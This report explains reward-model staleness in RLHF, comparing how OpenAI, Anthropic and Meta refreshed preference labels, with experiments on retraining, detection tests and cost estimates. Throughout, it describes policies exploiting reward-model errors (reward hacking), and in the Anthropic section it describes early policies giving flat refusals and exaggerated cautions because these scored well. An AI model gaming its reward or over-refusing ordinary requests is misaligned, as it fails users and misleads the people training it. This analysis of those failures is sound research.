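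OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model mostly on comparisons between answers from supervised models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that most of the prompts came from people trying out earlier InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained only on example answers. Even so, labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. A reward model trained mostly on older answers was therefore good enough for a large first improvement, as one would expect from the overoptimisation curves. The need for fresh labels grows when a developer tries to improve an already optimised policy.

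### Anthropic in 2022: a new reward model and policy about every week

Regular rounds were central to Anthropic's method. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters. At each turn the worker chose between two possible replies, and a conversation produced about four comparisons.

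In each round of the cycle described earlier, Anthropic trained a new reward model and a new policy. Bai and colleagues point out that this differs from the usual meaning of "online" training, which is to keep updating the same model. A new policy can pick up only through the data any behaviors that its predecessor learned from a faulty reward model.

Anthropic wanted the rounds to supply high-scoring answers, which were scarce in the data and which its reward models judged less reliably. It collected the data in three stages, each time from a better source of answers.

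| Stage | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model trained to behave as if it had been given a helpful-assistant prompt | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same model, with a reward model usually picking the best of 16 answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A succession of RLHF policies, updated about weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | None |

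Anthropic kept an average of about 4,400 comparisons a week during the online stage. It discarded any in which the worker chose the weakest level of preference, so many of the closest comparisons never reached the reward model.

RLHF also makes a policy's answers less varied, which would narrow the next round's data. Anthropic partly countered this by giving crowdworkers several policies at once, from different rounds and different points in the same training run. Anthropic could also use the workers' choices to tell which policy was better.

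Anthropic relied very little on the KL penalty to keep the policy close to familiar answers. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the KL divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Because it was so weak, the reward model had to stay accurate over a wider range of answers.

### When Anthropic's reward models began to disagree

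Checking a policy with new human comparisons is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues also devised a test that needed no new labels. They split the data from the base and rejection-sampling stages in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one of them, the train model, and used the other, the test model, only to check the results. When the reward models had 52 billion parameters, their scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 answers that the policy wrote during reinforcement learning. After that, the train model gave the policy higher scores than the test model did.

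The gap shows that the policy had begun to exploit errors peculiar to one half of the labels. It probably understates the problem, because the answers in both halves came from the same older models. A kind of answer those models never produced would be missing from both halves, and both reward models could overrate it. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two models' errors may be correlated. The test therefore mainly measures the effect of selection on random errors, and it could entirely miss a lack of coverage in the labels. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones, as in OpenAI's later simulations.

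As a more direct check, crowdworkers compared snapshots of the online policies from different points in training. The policies improved considerably, but the workers' preferences did not match the reward models' predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the shift in the policies' answers.

Some of Anthropic's results suggest that reward models can work on unfamiliar answers. Almost all the comparisons came from 52-billion-parameter models, so from the first step of training, much smaller policies gave answers unlike those in the data. Training was less stable for these policies, but even those more than fifty times smaller improved, which surprised Bai and colleagues. A small model's answers are mostly worse than those in the data, and recognising worse answers may be easier for a reward model than ranking unusually good ones.

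### How much did Anthropic's fresh labels help?

After the online stage, Anthropic tested its final reward model on held-out comparisons from each source. It ranked 74% of base pairs correctly, 70% of rejection-sampling pairs and 67% of online pairs. These differences don't measure staleness, because the reward model had trained on all three kinds of data. Bai and colleagues conclude that better answers are harder to tell apart. The online set was also the smallest, so having fewer training examples may explain some of the difference.

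In a related analysis of pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose. Bai and colleagues give three reasons: judging sophisticated answers takes more ability, the data contains few of them, and two high-scoring answers tend to be close in quality. Fresh labels mainly address the shortage of data.

The main evidence that the rounds worked is that crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies to those trained on the two earlier stages alone. Bai and colleagues note that this comparison was unfair because the online policies had about 20% more data and better training settings, including a reward model that could process twice as much text.

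They therefore ran a controlled experiment on helpfulness. They trained one reward model on the 44,000 base comparisons and another on the same total, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three stages. They trained one policy against each reward model, with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model had trained on the mixture. Replacing about two-thirds of the old labels with newer ones thus improved the policy without increasing the number of labels.

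This is better evidence than OpenAI's 2019 comparison, because dataset size and training settings were fixed and the answers came from a general-purpose assistant. But the result has several possible explanations. The group of crowdworkers changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved, so the newer labels may have been better as well as newer. They also mention that experienced workers may have drifted towards more obscure conversations, which could have had the opposite effect. The mixture included rejection-sampling data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the weekly RLHF rounds from that of the simpler stage before them. It also compared only one run of each kind.

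### Fresh labels have to cover good answers

Anthropic's harmlessness data shows why new comparisons don't always help. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the *more harmful* of each pair. The conversation continued from the chosen reply, so it became more harmful as it went on. The data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid and few of skilful answers to harmful requests.

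Early policies exploited this, since a flat refusal scored well and was easy to learn. Many also gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as advising users to seek therapy when they expressed mild displeasure. By then the policies' harmlessness scores were at the extreme upper end of the range in the training data, while their helpfulness scores were still well within it. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had overoptimised for harmlessness and underoptimised for helpfulness.

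More labels of the same kind would not have fixed this, because workers were still steering conversations towards bad answers. How labellers use a new policy's answers can matter as much as how recent the answers are. Anthropic partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. It also planned to have workers choose the best reply, so that the data would include answers that explain a refusal or try to talk the user out of a harmful plan.

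### Meta in 2023: fourteen weekly batches for Llama 2-Chat

Meta ran the same kind of loop on a much larger scale. For its chatbot, Llama 2-Chat, it collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw answers from two model variants, chose one, and recorded how much better it was. Meta had stopped collecting example answers after 27,540 and moved that effort to comparisons, partly because the supervised model's answers were often as good as those annotators wrote by hand.

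The batches grew quickly as Meta hired more annotators and they became more practised.

| Weeks | Comparisons | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 138,360 | 10% |
| 6–10 | 501,333 | 35% |
| 11–14 | 778,398 | 55% |

Meta's first batch had 5,561 comparisons and its last had 249,356, more than twice as many as all of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. Meta also deliberately collected more conversations with several turns, so the average comparison grew from 547 tokens to 1,008 and annotators had more to read in each one.

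Meta said it chose this schedule to avoid staleness, warning that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" without exposure to the newest model's answers. It collected comparisons with the latest version before tuning the next. It cited earlier research for this risk and reported no comparison with a policy trained with a reward model that had received no fresh labels. The 14 batches are good evidence that a large developer thought fresh labels were worth paying for, but they do not measure how much the labels helped.

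Meta collected labels weekly, but its policy went through only five versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, or about one for every three batches. Xiong and colleagues, cited earlier, describe Meta's practice as roughly weekly, which fits the label collection but not the policy updates. Meta says that it trained better reward models as batches came in, but not that it trained one each week. It did train reward models of several sizes on the growing weekly totals to study how accuracy increased with data, but that was an analysis and may not reflect the production schedule.

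### What went into Meta's reward models

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because it was hard for a single model to do well at both. It started each from a checkpoint of the chat model so that the reward model would have the same knowledge as the policy. Otherwise, the policy could invent a fact that the reward model couldn't recognise as false. A newer policy may therefore require a reward model that starts from a newer checkpoint, as well as newer labels.

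Meta also kept old data from elsewhere, about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. It used them at first because it still had few labels of its own. They came from other models, so they were off-policy from the beginning. Meta found no sign that they did harm and left them in, hoping the variety would make the reward models harder to exploit. It trained the final helpfulness model on all of its own helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of other data, drawn from its safety comparisons and the public datasets. It trained the safety model on its own safety data and Anthropic's harmlessness data, with 10% helpfulness data mixed in.

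Public data alone would probably not have been enough. On held-out helpfulness comparisons from Meta's own annotators, two publicly available reward models scored 52.8% and 53.8%, close to guessing, and GPT-4 scored 58.6%. Meta's helpfulness model scored 63.2%. Part of that advantage must come from training on Llama 2-Chat's answers, but part may come from learning Meta's guidelines and its annotators' tastes, and the test doesn't separate the two.

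Meta checked for overoptimisation by also scoring its policies with a more general reward model trained on public datasets. The scores from this model and Meta's own did not diverge, and Meta suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason. However, the two models could have shared some errors, as could the two that Anthropic trained on separate halves of its data.

Meta's own reward models rated Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after version 3, but other judges were less favourable. GPT-4 gave the latest version a smaller lead, though its win rate was still above 60%. In a separate test on helpfulness prompts, human raters preferred the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat to ChatGPT in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% a tie, which put it barely ahead. The prompts were different, so the figures do not directly measure reward model error, but they show why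 Meta checked its major versions with people.

### More and more near-ties

As Llama 2-Chat improved, annotators found it harder to choose between answers. Over the 14 batches, the share of pairs they marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply and the share marked "significantly better" fell, even though Meta had asked annotators for progressively harder prompts. Meta attributes this to both answers more often being good. The pairs came from different model variants, often the newest version and the one before, so the trend may also reflect successive versions becoming more alike.

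These near-ties lower a reward model's measured accuracy. The helpfulness model's accuracy on Meta's helpfulness test set depended heavily on how far apart the annotators thought the answers were. The two right-hand columns below use invented shares to show the effect of changing the mix.

| Annotator's rating | Reward model accuracy | Early batch (invented) | Late batch (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
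| Significantly better | 80.7% | 25% | 10% |
| Better | 67.5% | 25% | 20% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 25% | 30% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 25% | 40% |
| **Average accuracy** | | **66.0%** | **61.7%** |

The average falls by more than four points even though the reward model is as accurate as before on each kind of pair. A developer who saw only the average might conclude that the reward model had gone stale and buy labels to repair it. Comparing accuracy within each rating would show whether the reward model had changed.

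Meta used the ratings in training too. It added a margin to the reward model's loss, which required a wide gap between the two scores for a pair marked "significantly better" and no extra gap for a near-tie. With the smaller of two sets of margins, average accuracy rose from 62.5% to 63.0%. The larger margins helped more on clear pairs but made the model slightly worse on near-ties. Meta accepted some weakness on near-ties because it considered accuracy on clearly different answers most important for improving the policy. Anthropic had dealt with the same problem by dropping the weakest preferences.

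### Old answers also matter to the policy

Meta trained version 3 of Llama 2-Chat with rejection sampling, using only answers that version 2 had written. Version 3 improved overall but lost some abilities that earlier versions had. For example, it was worse at writing rhyming poems.

Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training set and reported a considerable improvement, but gave no figures. As the length example showed, a developer should keep old comparisons when retraining a reward model. Meta's experience suggests also keeping old answers for training the policy, at least when the policy learns by imitating selected answers. If version 2 rarely wrote rhyming poems, up-to-date labels would not have prevented the loss of rhyming ability, because the reward model can only select from the answers it is given.

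Meta also concluded that it had to readjust the temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are, as the model changed. The best temperature for rejection sampling changed after RLHF. For an RLHF version, it was about 1.2 to 1.3 when Meta sampled between 10 and 100 answers per prompt.

### The three programmes compared

The table compares OpenAI's 2019 system, which had the most frequent updates, with those of Anthropic and Meta.

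| | OpenAI, 2019 | Anthropic, 2022 | Meta, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Up to 60,000 in one run, most of them early | About 4,400 a week in the online stage | About 101,000 a week on average |
| Rounds | 20 reward models in one PPO run | About five, roughly weekly | 14 weekly batches, five policy versions |
| What was retrained | Reward model from scratch; policy continued | Reward model and policy, both new each round | Reward models as data arrived; a new policy version about every three batches |
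| Test of fresh labels | Same number of labels, original model's outputs only against a continuous refresh | Same number of labels and same settings, base data only against a mixture | None reported |
| Main uncertainty | Large differences between runs | Labellers may have improved over time | No version without fresh labels to compare |

Neither test varied how often the developer refreshed the labels. OpenAI compared 19 updates with none, and Anthropic compared a mixture of three stages with the first stage alone. A weekly schedule may have been better than a monthly one, or it may just have suited the labelling contractors and the researchers' working week.

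The programmes also differed in how much they depended on PPO. OpenAI used it throughout. Anthropic used it for its RLHF policies, but its 52,000 rejection-sampling comparisons came from a model that had undergone no reinforcement learning. Meta used only rejection sampling until version 4, and after that it applied PPO to a model that had already gone through rejection sampling. Most of Meta's policy versions therefore needed fresh comparisons and retrained reward models before it began using PPO, and avoiding PPO would not have reduced the labelling in those early rounds. Meta may not have collected most of its labels before it began using PPO, however, since more than half arrived in the last four weeks.

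## How should a round of relabelling and retraining be run?

The best-supported way to run a round is to label answers from the latest policy, add these labels to all earlier comparisons, retrain the reward model on the whole set, and start the new policy from the supervised model. Developers should use evidence from outside the reward model to decide when to stop training, because the reward model's score keeps rising after quality has begun to fall. Much of the evidence comes from one simulation with small models. The best interval between rounds is less certain. More frequent rounds seem to help, but they require more training.

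### The main experiment

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four complete rounds of RLHF and varied what each round kept from earlier ones. Their prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating RLHF. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers.

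In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model supplied the preferences. Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model, always from the same base model, and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. The KL penalty was only 0.0001, so policies could move far from their starting point. Every 300 steps, the reward model and the gold model both scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions. They ran most set-ups with eight random seeds.

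In the first round, the policy collapsed once its KL divergence passed about 200 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and its gold reward fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold reward even at high KL, regardless of which comparisons their reward models had trained on. The gap between the two models' scores narrowed from round to round but never closed.

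### Which answers to label, and how many

Wolf and colleagues labelled only the latest policy's answers. They argue that sampling from older policies would cost more and add little, since the developer already has labels for those policies' answers. *RLHF Workflow* describes a more general loop in which the two answers in a pair can come from different policies. This gives labellers more varied pairs, and Anthropic offered its crowdworkers several policies at once for the same reason.

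*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. To make pairs for labelling, Meta sampled answers from a pool of policies or had a model rewrite an answer. It then discarded pairs whose answers differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to judge by those features.

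Prompts also go stale. In a chat product, a prompt includes the conversation so far, and an earlier version of the model wrote half of it. Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on conversations with the latest model and the other on those with older versions. In a test on live users, the policy trained on recent conversations had 10.6% greater depth of engagement and 1.6% greater breadth than the other. These metrics measure how much people use the product, not the quality of the answers. The test also concerned the prompts for reinforcement learning, so it gives only indirect evidence about which conversations to label.

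There is less evidence on how many pairs to label. Wolf and colleagues used 1,000 per round in every set-up. A developer with a fixed budget should avoid making the first batch too small, given the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons found by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Later batches can be smaller if the reward model also trains on the earlier ones.

### Keeping old comparisons: freshness and quantity

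Wolf and colleagues compared three ways to build the reward model's training set, restarting the policy from the supervised model each time. The table shows the fourth round, with the first round for reference.

| Training set | Comparisons | Source of the answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1,000 | Supervised model | Collapse beyond about 200 nats |
| Latest comparisons only | 1,000 | Third-round policy | No collapse |
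| Equal samples from every round | 1,000 | Supervised model and three later policies | Slightly better than latest only |
| All comparisons pooled | 4,000 | Supervised model and three later policies | Best, especially from 50 to 200 nats |

Pooling makes the dataset fresher but also four times larger, so its success could be due to size alone. The first round and the latest-only set give a better test of freshness, because each reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons. Only the model trained on the latest-only set, which had answers from a recent policy, prevented the collapse. This is good evidence that freshness matters, although the latest-only set-up had just four seeds because computing power was limited.

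The number of comparisons also matters. Pooling beat equal sampling, which drew on the same rounds but used a quarter as many comparisons. The advantage may be unusually large here because 1,000 comparisons is so few. A developer who already collects 50,000 a round might gain less from keeping the old ones.

The experiment did not include a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the supervised model alone, so it does not show how far extra labels can make up for stale ones. The argument by Ackermann and colleagues implies that extra labels cannot fully make up for them if the reward model is too simple to fit people's preferences everywhere.

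*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) gives another reason to keep old data. Its method retrains the reward model on pairs from the start of training and on pairs that compare an updated policy's answer with its predecessor's. Using only the second kind made the reward model slightly worse, though it affected the policy less. The paper suggests that the early data keeps the reward model from forgetting what it had learned.

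Simulated labels probably make pooling look safer than it is. A gold model scores responses the same way in every round, so its old labels never conflict with its new ones. If a developer changes its guidelines or replaces its labellers, some old labels will be wrong by the new standard. Nie and colleagues credit the success of their pooled data to changing their guidelines as little as possible. If the guidelines change, the developer may need to relabel or drop the affected comparisons.

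### Combining reward models instead of data

The training set for a pooled reward model grows with every round. Wolf and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a small reward model on each round's comparisons and combining the results. They tested the average of the models' scores, the lowest of the scores, and a single model whose parameters were the average of all the others' parameters:

$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(x,y), \qquad r_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i(x,y), \qquad \phi_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\phi_i.$$

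Here r_i is the reward model from round i, with parameters φ_i. Averaging the models' scores or taking the minimum requires running all k models during PPO, while averaging their parameters requires running only one.

With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither averaging scores nor averaging parameters did clearly better than using the newest reward model alone, and pooling the data remained best. With 160 million parameters, taking the average or the minimum score worked much better, and both came close to pooling by the fourth round. Since the results changed when the reward model roughly doubled in size, these comparisons may not hold for commercial reward models, which can be hundreds of times larger.

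### Restarting the policy

Continuing from the latest policy avoids repeating earlier training but also preserves the policy's faults. Wolf and colleagues found that policies trained this way did not recover from overoptimisation. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Their answers had also become less varied, which left PPO fewer alternatives to reinforce. Policies restarted from the supervised model improved every round, even when comparisons were sampled the same way.

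A compromise is to start each round from parameters partway between the previous round's starting and final ones. Performance improved steadily on average with this method, and more so with the larger reward model. However, the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover, and the method never outperformed a full restart.

The result applies most clearly to policies that train for too long. Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 steps in every round with almost no KL penalty, so the policies they carried into the next round were often already damaged. OpenAI's 2019 system continued its policy through 19 reward model updates and still produced summaries that labellers preferred. Developers who stop each round early may be able to keep training the same policy safely, but restarting is safer when they are unsure whether the last policy overoptimised.

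Restarting also means that each new policy has to relearn what the last one learned. For Meta's character model, Nie and colleagues preserve some of that progress in the training data. They start supervised training from the Llama 3.1 checkpoint, using high-scoring answers to recent user prompts, and rebuild this set for every new version. The new model can then learn good behavior from earlier models without inheriting their parameters, but it can also learn faults that the reward model scored highly.

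### When to stop a run, and when to stop the rounds

The collapse at 200 nats depends on the reward model, the data and the training method, and Wolf and colleagues moved it by running more rounds. Other developers therefore cannot adopt 200 nats as their own limit, and need some way to judge quality during the run.

*EvalStop* (2026) compares stopping rules for platforms that run many RLHF jobs. Its own rule, which uses outside evaluations, stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were exploiting the reward model. Stopping when the training loss flattened caught only 38.3% of the bad runs and stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss flattens at a similar point in both. Stopping at a fixed point in training cut short 64.5% of healthy runs. A fixed number of steps per round is simple to schedule, but it can end a round well before the reward model stops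 being useful.

Stopping training at the right time can also work better than a KL penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector of reward model exploitation to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting policies did better than those trained on a standard reward model with a KL penalty. The penalty restrains the policy throughout training, including early on, when the reward model is still reliable.

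Later rounds help less than earlier ones. In most of Wolf and colleagues' set-ups, gains faded after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Ideally, the process would reach a reward model that stays the same when the developer retrains it on answers from the policy it was used to train. Wolf and colleagues point out that steady progress towards such a model is guaranteed in theory only if small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the policy's answers. PPO can turn a small change in scores into a large change in behaviour, so the guarantee does not apply.

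A commercial developer may have reasons to continue after the third round, because new features bring new prompts and new kinds of answer. Meta's character model, for example, gained image generation in its ninth version. Results from four rounds on a fixed set of tasks cannot show when such a developer should stop.

### How to tell that a reward model is stale

The most direct test of a reward model is to label new pairs from the latest policy, keep them out of training, and count how often the model agrees with the labellers. Nie and colleagues report results of this kind for four reward models, each trained on all comparisons up to a given month of 2024. The figures are for conversations that annotators read rather than took part in.

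| Reward model's latest data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model was much less accurate on the next batch than on the batch it was trained on. Retraining restored its accuracy without making it worse on older batches. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves, the September model's accuracy on the later batches was 50% to 51%, about the same as guessing.

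But the September model was no worse on the December batch than on the October one. If a changing policy were the only cause, the model's accuracy should have kept falling as the policy moved further away. One month of change may have been enough to cause the whole drop, or the batches may have differed in other ways, such as their users, characters or annotators. To separate these causes, a developer can add an older policy's answers to the same prompts to the new batch. If the reward model also fails on those answers, the prompts or the labellers have probably changed.

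Small test sets and noisy labels can hide real changes in accuracy. With 1,000 pairs and an accuracy of 65%, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three people label each pair. Training raised the reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on pairs where all three agreed, but left it at 59.0% on a test set that used one person's label per pair. They found that single labels were good enough for training. A developer can therefore collect repeated labels only for the test set, though limiting the test to unanimous pairs leaves out the close calls.

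A second reward model is a cheaper way to catch mistakes in the first. When Meta trained the twelfth version of its character model, it beat the previous version 70.7% of the time on the reward signal based on user conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on the signal based on internal conversations. In live use, breadth of engagement barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a large disagreement between the signals as a warning and try to keep the win rate below 65%, ideally around 60%. That limit is based mainly on one failure. Later versions did better, but the limit may not be the only reason, because Meta had also changed its data and annotation guidelines to reduce emojis. Like Anthropic's split-data test, this check also misses any mistake that both reward models share.

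Wolf and colleagues propose comparing the whole distribution of scores, because average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. They rescale both reward models' scores to the same mean and spread, then measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy statistic. In every round, the difference from the gold model's scores grew again at high KL, even when the averages were close. The statistic ignores which answer received which score, so two reward models that rank the same answers in opposite orders could still produce identical distributions.

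Human comparisons between the old and new policies test whether a higher reward model score reflects a real improvement. Both policies' answers should appear in the same labelling batch, so that a change in the labellers' standards affects them equally. In Meta's tests, annotators saw an answer from each model at every turn, and the system picked one at random to continue the conversation. This kept the history from favouring whichever model the annotators had preferred in earlier turns.

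A human win rate closer to 50% than the reward model's win rate isn't enough to show staleness. If the reward model prefers the new policy on a share w of pairs and agrees with people on a share a of them, whichever policy it prefers, the expected human win rate is

$$h = a\,w + (1-a)(1-w).$$

If the reward model prefers the new policy in 57% of comparisons (w) and agrees with human raters 65% of the time (a), the human win rate (h) is only 52%. Before launch, the reward model's win rates for Meta's new versions over their predecessors ranged from 53.6% to 57.6%, while human win rates ranged from 50.2% to 52.5%. An imperfect but unchanged reward model could explain that gap. The worrying pattern is a rise in w with no rise in h. Checking for it takes about 2,400 human comparisons for a margin of error of two points, and the test misses any fault that both policies share.

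Other signals need no new labels. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* recommends tracking the distribution of scores and the rate at which the system rejects answers. But Nie and colleagues found that longer conversations received lower scores, so a change in what users talk about could look like a change in quality. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compares the policy's internal activations on eight normal answers and eight overoptimised ones, and finds clear differences between the groups. Sixteen examples are too few to show how often a detector based on these differences would raise a false alarm.

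Even a reliable sign of bad behaviour does not always mean that a new reward model is needed. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from their reward model, yet the policy's average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per answer over 120 training steps. The policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the prompts, so they had to clean the prompts.

### How often to refresh

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared three refresh schedules. They trained a 9-billion-parameter policy on up to 200,000 comparisons, with a larger reward model simulating the labellers. The offline method took every pair from the initial policy. The periodic method started a new round after every 25,600 comparisons, pooled the data and restarted both the policy and its reward model. The online method updated both models after every 64 comparisons without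 restarting them.

The periodic and online methods both did much better than the offline method with the same number of labels. Asghari and colleagues state that periodic training improves as the interval shrinks, but they used only one interval in their experiments. Their online method also sampled 16 answers to each prompt and trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, so its results cannot be attributed to frequent updates alone. The same simulator supplied the labels and was used to evaluate the results, and it produced labels instantly, which human labellers cannot do.

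Frequent updates brought a problem of their own. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant ε to the training signal for each answer:

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon.$$

With ε, the signals for the two answers in a pair add up to 2ε instead of zero, which slightly favours answers that the policy already writes.

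The periodic method's main drawback is the amount of training it requires. If a developer splits N comparisons into k equal rounds and retrains the reward model after each round on all the data so far, it processes N(k + 1)/2 comparisons in total. The table compares this total with the gain of βd log k from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's untested estimate, where d is the distance the policy moves and β describes how quickly overoptimisation sets in.

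| Rounds | Reward model training, relative to one round | Estimated extra gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.69βd |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.39βd |
| 8 | 4.5 | 2.08βd |
| 16 | 8.5 | 2.77βd |

Each doubling of the number of rounds, k, adds the same gain but nearly doubles the extra training. The estimate doesn't account for the first reward model having fewer labels when a fixed number is split into more rounds. If the policy restarts each round, the developer also has to do k full policy runs.

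Some recent methods update the reward model at every training step. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) does this for a model that scores written critiques. It first updates the scorer on examples that have human feedback, using the policy's latest critiques, and then scores the rest. *The Flip Side of RLHF* also updates its reward model at every step, but trains it on groups of the policy's own answers without new human labels. Both methods adapt quickly, but neither collects new human judgements at every step.

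A practical schedule for a developer who uses human labellers is to label a small test batch from the current policy at regular intervals and buy a full batch when the reward model's accuracy falls by more than the margin of error. The developer can then add the test pairs to the training set, so few labels are wasted. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest checking soonest after the first round, when the reward model has been trained only on the supervised model's answers and overoptimisation is most severe.

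## What does a round cost, and how does that compare with PPO?

For Llama 2-Chat, comparisons probably cost far more than the computing time for PPO. The best public estimate is that Meta paid about $8 million for its comparisons, while a PPO run on its largest model would have cost $37,000 to $73,000 if it used 1,000 GPUs. In smaller projects, PPO can cost more than the comparisons. A batch of a few thousand comparisons costs less than a PPO run of that size, and a small team may spend more on the engineers who get PPO working than on labels or GPUs.

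### A cost formula for one round

The cost of one round is roughly

$$C = Np + Eq + g\,(H_{\text{RM}} + mH_{\pi} + H_{\text{idle}}) + SwT.$$

The developer buys N new comparisons at price p and E evaluation judgements at price q. A GPU costs g per hour. Training the reward model takes H_RM GPU-hours, and each policy run takes H_π. The developer makes m policy runs, including failed runs and runs made only to tune settings. H_idle is the number of hours reserved GPUs sit unused while the developer waits for labels. S people work on the round for T weeks, at w per person per week.

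The table shows which costs recur and which ones a developer would still pay with DPO.

| Cost | With PPO and fresh labels | With DPO on a fixed dataset | With DPO and fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Every round | Once, or never if the dataset is public | Every round |
| Evaluation judgements | Every round | For each version tested | Every round |
| Reward model training | Every round | Never | Only if a reward model also ranks answers |
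| Policy training | Every round, with constant sampling | Once, without sampling | Every round, with sampling only between rounds |
| Building the PPO system | Mostly in the first round | Never | Never |
| Managing labellers | Every round | Only while collecting the dataset | Every round |
| Waiting for labels | Every round | Only before training starts | Every round |

A developer who replaces PPO with DPO but keeps buying fresh labels saves nothing on labeling. The large saving comes from using a fixed dataset, which a developer can also do with PPO.

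The formula leaves out the cost of launching a product late. It also treats the terms as independent, although they affect one another. For example, a larger reward model may need fewer labels for the same accuracy, but it makes every PPO run more expensive.

### What Meta probably paid for its comparisons

Meta has not published what it paid, so the estimates come from outside the company. The best-known is by Nathan Lambert, an RLHF researcher then at Hugging Face, who published it in his newsletter, Interconnects, in July 2023. In *Llama 2*, he first estimated that the comparisons cost about $20 million, then changed the figure to "$8million+" within a day or so. He explained in *Llama 2 follow-up* that he had confused prompts with conversation turns, and that there were about four turns per prompt.

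The correction is approximate. Dividing $20 million by four gives $5 million, but a note on the original post says the error was a factor of two, which gives $10 million. The post's summary still gives $25 million. A later Interconnects post, *Alignment-as-a-service*, gives $6 million to $10 million, based on the price per comparison in known public contracts.

At $8 million for 1,418,091 comparisons, each comparison costs $5.64. The range of $6 million to $10 million gives $4.23 to $7.05 per comparison. The calculations below use $5.64.

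### What a PPO run cost

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations and that each iteration on the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds, so a run lasted about 18 to 37 hours. The paper does not report how many GPUs were used. Assuming 1,000 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour, a run would cost between $37,000 and $73,000.

The other estimates in the table use the same GPU price.

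| Item | Assumptions | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 1,418,091 at $5.64 | $8.0 million |
| One PPO run | 1,000 GPUs for 18–37 hours | $37,000–$73,000 |
| Training one reward model | 70 billion parameters; one pass over all 2.9 million comparisons, including public ones; 100 trillion useful operations per GPU per second | $8,000 |
| Final human evaluation | About 18,600 pairs of answers, three raters each, at $5.64 a rating | $314,000 |
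| Staff | Eight people for 14 weeks, at $300,000 a year each | $646,000 |

Reward model training is cheap by comparison. If Meta had retrained both its helpfulness and safety models on the full dataset after every weekly batch, the 28 training runs would have cost about $227,000. This is an overestimate, because the datasets were smaller for most of the project.

Evaluation was more expensive than a PPO run. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test its reward models, and those 14,000 labels cost about $79,000 at $5.64 each. To save money, it used reward model scores to choose among candidate policies and kept human evaluation for major versions. It also sampled from both the new and the previous policy in the next labelling batch, so it could compare the two at no extra cost.

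The staff estimate is the least certain. It assumes eight people, the middle of the six to ten that Interconnects suggests as a minimum for this kind of RLHF. The minimum is that high partly because managing contracts and working closely with outside labelling companies takes time, so part of the staff cost belongs to labelling rather than PPO.

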